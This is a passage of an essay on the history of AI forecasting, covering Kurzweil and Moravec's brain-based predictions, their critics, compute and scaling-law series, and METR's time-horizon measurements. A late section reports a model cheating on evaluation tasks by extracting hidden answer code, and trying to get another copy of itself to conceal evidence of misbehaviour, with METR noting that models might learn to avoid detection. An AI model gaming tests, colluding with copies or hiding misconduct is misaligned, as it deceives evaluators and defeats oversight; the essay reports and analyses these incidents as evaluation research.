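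Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known version of the software objection. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that Kurzweil's dates required a "massive acceleration" in our understanding of the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would succeed by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

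They expected neuroscience to slow down, because each discovery about the brain tends to uncover more complexity that scientists must then explain. They also doubted that better scans would be enough. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't tell you how to simulate its flight, because you also need to know how the parts work together. Moravec had used flight to make nearly the opposite point, that engineers with enough power can build something that flies without copying a bird.

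Kurzweil answered within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen didn't seem to have read the book whose title he was parodying. His most interesting argument was that the brain's initial design can't contain more information than the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. He concluded that the trillions of connections in an adult brain must come from a much shorter set of instructions, plus learning.

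That is evidence against the idea that scientists would have to work out every connection separately. It is little evidence of how long they would need to find the recipe, since a short program can be very hard to discover. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the disagreement is about how fast the relevant understanding grows. Kurzweil believed it was growing exponentially and would arrive in time for the hardware, but he never compared its pace with that of hardware or measured it in years.

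Kurzweil fairly objected to critics who thought he relied on speed alone. In his letter to Searle, he pointed out that he had called computing power necessary but not sufficient, and that his main thesis concerned reverse-engineering the brain. By 2001 he cited mathematical models of several dozen brain regions and expected a complete map within thirty years. Searle replied that the 1999 book had almost nothing about how the brain works and a great deal about superior hardware.

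AI companies eventually took the route that Allen and Greaves had listed last, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data without a detailed map of the brain. Allen and Greaves were right that brain science wouldn't produce the software on Kurzweil's schedule, but the companies didn't have to wait for brain science.

### Do exponentials last?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, some of whose historical data Kurzweil had used, argued in 2006 that growth eventually runs into limits and that its full course is S-shaped. The standard equation for such a curve is

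P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the year in which growth reaches half the ceiling. At any moment the growth rate is r(1 − P/K). When P is still tiny compared with K, this is almost exactly r, and the curve looks exponential.

An approaching ceiling is hard to see on a chart. Suppose computing power doubles every two years while the ceiling is far away. When it reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, and the doubling time has lengthened to about 2.2 years. Most forecasters would take that for noise, yet extrapolating the two-year doubling from that point would pass the ceiling in less than seven years. Kurzweil expected a new technology to take over each time an old one reached its limit, but past data can't show where the final ceiling is, or whether it is above or below the brain estimate.

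In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) objected to how far people extended the trend. Moore's law had held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it, and other fields had no such plan. His example was devices that read signals from the brain, which let people send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. Enthusiasts expected these devices to match the speed of speech by 2020. Growth at the same rate would have brought them to about 180,000 letters a minute by then, roughly two hundred times faster than people talk. Nordmann pointed out that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and faster electronics wouldn't change that.

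He also denied that technology in general was speeding up. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, while he, born in 1956, had mainly seen information technology spread. This is an effective argument against Kurzweil's claim that all progress accelerates, but it doesn't undermine the hardware charts, whose prices economists had checked. One reader replied on the magazine's website that the history of acceleration was only supporting evidence, and that what mattered was whether people could get enough processing power to make an AI that improves itself.

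The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a gloomier reason to doubt steady progress. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" against a background of malice, stupidity and greed, and he feared that this time people, rather than machines, could wipe out humanity.

### Uploading, resurrection and the reader's patience

Few readers saw the charts in isolation. In *Mind Children*, Moravec moved from robot vision and computer prices to the robot surgeon from his 1978 essay. In the new version, the patient stays awake and can press a button to compare each piece of the simulation with the original tissue. Moravec also imagined computers that would reconstruct the past in enough detail to resurrect everyone who had ever lived, which he thought "might be fun". Penrose called the surgery passage horrific. He called the resurrection plan a "total misconception",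 arguing that nobody could ever know the present state of the world accurately enough to run it backwards. His main complaint about the book was that Moravec didn't show readers where established science ended and speculation began.

The sober chapters could also make the wild ones more believable. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a mostly admiring review for The New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) felt obliged to treat even Moravec's most outlandish predictions with respect because Moravec was so candid about how hard it is to make a robot move. Leithauser still thought Moravec had neglected the "darker psychological and moral implications". Nine years later Holt saw *Robot* as two books, a sober one on robotics and a "lotus-eating" one on the future. He recalled that a Washington Post reviewer had called *Mind Children* "the most lurid book ever published by Harvard University Press".

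Kurzweil had a similar credibility problem. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces his interest in future technology to his father's death and describes his certainty that his father will be back. The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?* quotes the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who wrote in Science that his blunders in history and philosophy inspired "little confidence in his imaginings about the future". In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan introduced an interview by listing Yudkowsky among the "smart people who believe things I find preposterous", along with a geneticist who believed that Jesus rose from the dead.

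It is hard to know how many people dismissed the forecasts for reasons like these, but there is at least one first-hand account. A commenter on *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* first came across the singularity in a list of pseudosciences. The article about it was full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, so the commenter dismissed the whole subject, while still believing that AI was achievable and would change the world profoundly. But Penrose and Searle would surely have rejected strong AI even if it had been presented more soberly, because their arguments don't depend on how its proponents write.

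Some critics saw the danger. Penrose wrote that if thinking is computation, it is our "virtually inevitable fate" that computers will become our masters, and that people would eventually have to face something like Moravec's future. He didn't pursue this because he rejected the premise. He also had a smaller worry, about computer viruses, that didn't depend on it. Moravec had discussed viruses that might mutate and evolve outside human control, and Penrose found it "alarming" that Moravec could contemplate losing control so calmly.

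The enthusiasm disturbed others more than the forecast did. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, treats the prediction that humanity will end as less remarkable than its authors' "wholehearted advocacy of that result". Readers repelled by that attitude had a moral reason to reject the books, but that reason has no bearing on whether the prediction is true.

### Bill Joy accepts the trend and sounds an alarm

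The charts did lead to one famous warning. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" for Wired in April 2000 after meeting Kurzweil, according to The New Atlantis. Joy had long assumed that Moore's law would run out around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue until about 2030, when computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is twenty doublings, one every 18 months. Joy thought this would be enough computing power to build the machines that Kurzweil and Moravec had described.

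Joy used the trend to estimate when intelligent robots might be possible, but he needed a separate argument for the danger. He argued that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, whereas intelligent robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines might all be able to copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do enormous harm. He proposed that people give up research in the most dangerous fields. Kurzweil objected that this would sacrifice great benefits, that only a totalitarian government could enforce it, and that it would drive the work underground.

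John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that Joy had projected the technology forward without considering how governments, courts, markets and protest movements would change its course. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable a few years earlier, until public opposition slowed it. Brown and Duguid were right that a technology's trend doesn't determine what people will do with it. But opponents of modified crops were reacting to products that already existed. Joy had in mind a case where the first serious accident is irreversible, which gives society less chance to correct its course.

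Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec met on 1 April 2000 at a Stanford symposium. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organized it because he thought the subject deserved serious treatment. In his announcement, which Leitl (2000) forwarded to a mailing list, Hofstadter called the scenarios in Kurzweil's and Moravec's books surrealistic, but wrote that the books were "not the works of crackpots". The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* puts the audience at 700 to 800.

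*Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, an account by an attendee, csy, shows that the speakers disagreed little about hardware. None seemed to expect Moore's law to stop holding, and none thought intelligent machines impossible, though Hofstadter admitted that he had invited no serious naysayers. Joy explained that he was afraid because he believed the technology would keep advancing. He called for restraint to avoid the "democratization of evil", but csy couldn't tell what kind of restraint he wanted.

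John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a kind of artificial evolution, was the most sceptical about timing. He said that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law" and cited the game of Go. Every extra row and column on the board multiplies the number of positions, so a slightly larger game can cancel years of gains in computer speed. This reasoning was a poor guide to progress in Go, where a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016 by learning which positions deserved attention. Holland also said that predictions thirty years ahead had always been wrong "except in the cases where there is a strong theory behind it". The hardware charts had no theory behind them as strong as the one behind the Keeling curve.

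The argument over danger was mostly about nanotechnology. Ralph Merkle wanted more research into whether molecular machines would favour attackers or defenders. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured, and Merkle said he wasn't sure. Another attendee recalled that Joy then polled the audience about nanotechnology. About half thought it favoured attackers and a third defenders. But when Merkle asked who wanted more study, over two thirds raised their hands.

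Late in the afternoon Kurzweil read out an invented press release in which Joy gave up developing software and hardware because they might do harm. Everyone laughed except Joy. According to the Integrity Papers, Kurzweil conceded within half an hour that going full speed ahead on everything was probably naive and that some caution was wise.

### The AAAI panel

The main professional society for AI researchers took up the question in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel of leading researchers with Bart Selman as co-chair. They met at Asilomar in California, following the example of the biologists who had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz (2014) recalls in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that one group studied the near term, another the speculative long term, and a third the legal and ethical problems.

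Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why researchers felt comfortable. It also recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, which suggests that its members saw some cause for concern.

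In his slides for *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, he says, because machine perception was finally starting to work. Moravec had argued since 1976 that perception needed far more computing power than was available, but most researchers waited to see it work before drawing conclusions.

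The panel's report, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), reappeared in a 2012 collection of essays on the singularity, with a commentary that contrasts the singularity with climate change. The commentator wrote that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness for help" because more and more people would join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons". The prediction about how many people would join was a good one, but people who join for happy reasons may well be slow to look for dangers.

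### The people who believed the charts

Some technologists accepted the forecasts long before the AI profession did. Lanier wrote in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* that a large number of his friends and colleagues believed in some version of the predicted upheaval. An anonymous commenter on csy's report of the Stanford symposium claimed that many scientists in neural networks, machine learning and robotics had chosen their careers because Moore's law might let them build intelligent machines within their lifetimes.

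Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is the clearest case. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg said he had formed his expectations around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data would grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that algorithms able to use more of both would become ever more valuable, giving people a strong incentive to find them. Kurzweil had relied on brain scans to explain how better hardware would lead to more capable AI. Legg's argument about incentives explains part of that link, and it is much closer to what happened.

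Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010, also published dates for human-level AI. In 2011 he gave it a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, and at the end of that year he repeated a forecast with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. In the earlier set of answers he also named AI as his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. Asked how likely human extinction would be soon after human-level AI, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

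Many of the people who took the trend seriously knew one another. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, in 2000, at first to bring the singularity about. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded an annual conference of that name in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Kurzweil gave the keynote that year, and Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* lists Bostrom, Hofstadter, Drexler, Thiel and Yudkowsky among the other speakers. Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, has said that he went to the 2010 summit with Legg, whom Kurzweil's book had helped to convince, hoping to meet Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors.

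Hofstadter doubted the timing until many years later, when he changed his mind. But *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot* reports that at one of the Stanford meetings he worried that mainstream scientists were neither taking the central ideas seriously nor finding serious arguments against them. In an interview that Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* reported in 2008, he said of the future Kurzweil predicted that "it certainly would spell the end of human life".

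Bostrom took the danger more seriously than most of the other speakers and moved away from their word "singularity". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he complained that people had used it in many senses and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He preferred "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence". He also wrote that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously didn't need to rest on fitting curves or extrapolating past growth. The book discusses hardware and possible dates, but Bostrom based his warning on arguments about what goals a superintelligent machine might have and whether its makers could control it.

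## 2017 to 2026: series that measure computing and capability

By the time Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, AI researchers had started using far more computing in their largest projects, mostly by running more chips at once. Price-performance charts can't show this increase. Later series measure more of the steps between cheap computing and capable machines. Some count the operations used to train a system, others relate those operations to its performance, and the newest estimate the length of the tasks the finished system can complete.

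### Counting operations

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates the compute used to train well-known AI systems. The company called this "the number most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". It preferred this measure to the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre because only a limited number of chips can usefully work on one model at a time.

OpenAI's chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* runs from a 2012 image classifier to a 2017 Go program. Over those years, the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase. Chips improved, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more of them in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

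AlexNet shows how the estimates work. Its makers ran 1.2 million images through the network 90 times. One image takes about 0.75 billion steps, each a multiplication and an addition, and learning from the result makes the whole job three times as large:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Training time and chip speed give a second estimate, which serves as a check on the first. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each rated at 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. OpenAI assumed that the chips achieved a third of that speed, which gives about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two methods don't always agree this closely, and OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three.

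OpenAI later extended the series back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. Moravec's chart of the computers used in AI is flat for most of that time, probably because he looked at the machines ordinary researchers used, while OpenAI picked prominent machine-learning results.

The choice of headline results also affected the 3.4-month figure. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found that computing use doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much computing as other systems of the time. AlphaGo Zero belongs to this group, so a single line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero combines steady growth with a jump.

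Later training runs support the correction. The largest that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's language model Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 3,500 times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, or one doubling every eight months. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run in mid-2025 would have been about 50,000 times bigger than Grok 4's. OpenAI had written that cost would eventually slow the trend and suggested only that it could last "several more years".

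Language models started from a smaller base and have grown faster. The fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds since 2020 means a doubling every 5.2 months and a roughly 10,000-fold increase overall. The 90 percent interval is fairly narrow, at fourfold to sixfold growth a year, but many of the recent data points are outsiders' estimates because AI companies now publish few details of how they train their models.

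These series show that AI projects used more computing, which the price charts could only suggest, but they don't show that the extra computing made the systems better. OpenAI wrote in a 2018 post that more computing "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but the post has no data on performance.

### From computing to prediction error

Some of that data already existed. At the Chinese technology company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) had trained neural networks on larger and larger sets of examples in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that in all four fields the error followed the same kind of formula:

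error = a × D^(−b)

Here D is the amount of training data, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The exponent b ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. Ten times the data therefore cut the error by about 15 percent in language, the slowest case, and by about 55 percent in the fastest. Better network designs reduced a but hardly changed b. The Baidu team found a pattern that held in several unrelated fields, whereas Banko and Brill had found steady gains from more text on one small language problem.

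Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), mostly at OpenAI, included computing itself in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure its error, researchers take the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, and average −ln p over a long text. A perfect predictor would score zero. Kaplan's group trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and found that when they used computing efficiently, the error L depended on training compute C like this:

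L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

The constant C₀ cancels out when comparing two amounts of computing:

L(10C)/L(C) = 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

Ten times the computing therefore cuts the prediction error by about 11 percent. A model with an error of 3.0 typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−3), or 5 percent. With ten times the computing, the error falls to about 2.67 and the typical probability rises to 6.9 percent. Halving the error would require 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing, which would take between eight and nine years even at the current growth rate of fivefold a year.

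The gains are small but very regular, and some of the paper's trends hold across more than seven powers of ten. The relation also covers a much wider range of subjects than Thompson's chess experiments. Because the model predicts text of all kinds, including recipes, legal arguments and computer code, a single curve reflects its progress in many fields at once.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the formula couldn't hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable and the error can't fall to zero. They calculated that their formulas would start contradicting each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Their advice on how to use additional computing failed sooner. They had recommended that a team with ten times the computing make its model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

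Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in the same proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the computing. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher (70 billion against 280 billion) but used more than four times as much text, for about the same total computing. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Later studies traced the disagreement with Kaplan's group largely to technical choices, such as how the researchers counted parameters and tuned the training of small models.

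Hoffmann's formula also includes the part of the error that no model can remove:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the unavoidable error, which the paper estimates at 1.69. With the published exponents, ten times the computing, split in the best way between parameters and tokens, cuts the error above E by about 30 percent. If a model's total error is 2.0, that lowers it by less than 5 percent, so Kaplan's 11 percent is too optimistic for large models. These constants are also uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from the original paper's charts and got noticeably different values.

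Companies have since moved away from Hoffmann's recipe as well. They often train a smaller model on much more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of users. Since 2024 they have also put large amounts of computing into letting models reason at length before they answer, and into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers were right. A curve that relates next-token error to training compute doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning for longer.

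### Why a lower error isn't an ability

A fall in average error from 3.0 to 2.67 doesn't show whether the model has learned to do long division. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict or unimportant, and a very important ability may affect only a few of them.

A steady rise in a model's accuracy per step can also look like a sudden leap if only finished answers are counted. Suppose a calculation takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the calculation in about 0.5 percent of attempts (0.9⁵⁰). At 95 percent per step it succeeds in about 8 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent in about 60 percent.

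Further training can change what a model is useful for without much increase in scale. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI trained models to follow instructions. They found that people preferred the answers of one such model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

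Researchers can sometimes use the formula to forecast an ability. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its success on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most one thousandth. But OpenAI said some abilities remained hard to predict.

Other series measure ability directly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark soon becomes too easy, so Epoch AI combines many of them in its Capabilities Index. The index uses published scores to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. As with chess ratings, only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since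 September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to training compute for the whole period since 2020, so the speedup in capability is probably due in large part to the new methods.

Epoch AI estimated that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade came from larger scale. This is at the upper end of the range that Grace's survey left for hardware, although scale now includes higher spending as well as cheaper chips.

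### The length of task an AI can complete

An index score of 150 means little to anyone who doesn't follow AI. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wanted a measure in human terms. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long those tasks take people.

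The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, training a simple classifier takes about 45 minutes, and the longest take more than 20 hours. METR paid skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do them as quickly as possible. For each task it took the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. Researchers estimated the time for tasks that nobody had tried or managed to finish.

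An AI model then attempts each task several times, using tools such as a command line, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs, the probability of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 percent time horizon and β determines how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6. The formula gives an 82 percent chance on a one-hour task, 50 percent at 12 hours and 30 percent at 48 hours. The model reaches 80 percent only on tasks of about 70 minutes or less.

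According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. When GPT-5 attempted tasks around its own time horizon, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

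The 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows some later estimates. The first three rows predate a March 2026 correction that mostly affected newer models.

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
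| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 61 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

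Recent growth has been faster than the original trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still gives a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019, but 131 days, or a little over four months, since 2023. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The older trend implied a little under 20 hours. Less than two months after her prediction, Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

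### How much depends on the tasks?

METR's time-horizon graph has become the most quoted chart of AI progress. One group of forecasters called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. It still deserves at least as much suspicion as Moravec's charts did.

The biggest weakness of METR's series is that its results depend on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, revising some and dropping others. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The change in tasks alone made progress since 2023 look about a fifth faster than it had with the old tasks, which gave a doubling time of 165 days.

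Long tasks are especially scarce. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it expects to take them at least eight hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks METR used to test Mythos Preview were 16 hours or longer. METR now marks every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

With so few hard tasks, minor choices in the analysis can change the estimates a lot. METR (2026) examined these choices after finding a mistake in its own method, a mathematical penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow and raised the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive. If METR leaves out the tasks it has published, the model's time horizon drops from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because of four machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. Surprisingly, the time horizon also falls,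 to nine hours, if METR counts the model as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This is because the model fails a few very easy tasks, which flattens the curve and pushes its midpoint to the right.

METR replies that the published intervals already allow for the choice of tasks, often by a factor of two in each direction, and that reasonable changes to the analysis usually stay within them. That's a fair defence of the intervals, but with intervals that wide, Cotra is right not to take a figure like 12 hours literally.

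The human times are another source of error. METR's analysis suggests that 80 percent of its researchers' guesses of these times are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest times on such a list are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which would make the best models look better than they are. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

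The growth rate is much more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. As with Moravec's brain estimate, such an error has little effect on the dates. At a doubling time of 131 days, it changes the date at which AI reaches a given time horizon by only about five months. This reasoning fails if the error grows with task length, for example if METR gave harder tasks to better people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

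It is also unclear whether the time a task takes a human measures its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from a three-minute time horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of their apparent progress in those years required little improvement in ability. For the same reason, the rapid growth since then is more impressive.

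In June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of these a sound measurement.

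### Work that a computer can't mark

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions, and software can check the answers automatically. METR agrees with critics that most jobs lack these features. It compares the time horizon to what a new employee or outside contractor could do, since someone who already knows a project would finish the same work faster. It also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work on other fields, the trends were similarly exponential, but the time horizons differed widely. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

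*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers judged. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on these open-ended tasks too. METR rated the newer Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while the models of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

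Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about what this gap means.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam concluded from OpenAI's data and similar data from Google that forecasters rely on the wrong charts. Naam used Epoch AI's index to estimate METR-style time horizons for the newest models. At 80 percent success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizons OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

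If the gap stayed constant, it would delay any given level of real-world ability by about five doublings, or a little under two years. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80 percent success rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This is weak evidence, since the comparison covers only a few months and OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. The internal data are still good evidence that the time horizon overstates what AI can do in real research.

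### From capability to harm

None of these series measures how much harm a more capable system is likely to do. Arrhenius's calculation let people convert a rise in carbon dioxide into degrees of warming, but no formula converts a time horizon of 16 hours into a probability of disaster. The same skill can be used to repair a company's network or break into it. Estimating the danger would also require knowing how often a system would attempt something harmful or help a person do so, whether anyone would stop it in time, and how much damage would follow.

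Evaluators currently rely on argument to infer risk from capability. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models. It concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, and it considered limited ability a more important safeguard against a catastrophic loss of control than good behaviour. This approach is reasonable for clearing a model that isn't capable enough to be very dangerous, but it becomes less useful with each doubling of the time horizon. METR expects a model's goals and behaviour to matter more as its abilities grow.

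A series that counted bad behaviour would be hard to interpret. The rate of cheating depends partly on how the instructions are worded. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, since this suggested that it would notice worse ones. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A falling count would therefore not necessarily mean that models had become safer.

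## 2020 to 2026: brain-based forecasts return and the old ones are scored

The newer series track how fast AI is improving, but none shows how much computing a machine would need to do everything people can. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra went back to the brain to estimate that amount. She was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and wanted to know how soon to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She put the chance of it at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she wrote that the particular numbers were "very much in flux".

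### From running a brain to training one

Like Moravec, Cotra started by estimating how fast a computer must run to do what a brain does. She then accounted for the cost of training, the growth of AI budgets and the effect of better algorithms.

For the brain she relied on a 2020 report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who concluded that it probably does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. In *Biological Anchors*, a long review, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) gives the simplest version of the reasoning. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each synapse passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as about one FLOP, which makes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Moravec's 1988 estimate is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and his 1998 estimate and Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ fall inside it. Three decades after Moravec's 1988 estimate, the highest and lowest plausible figures still differed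 by a factor of 10,000.

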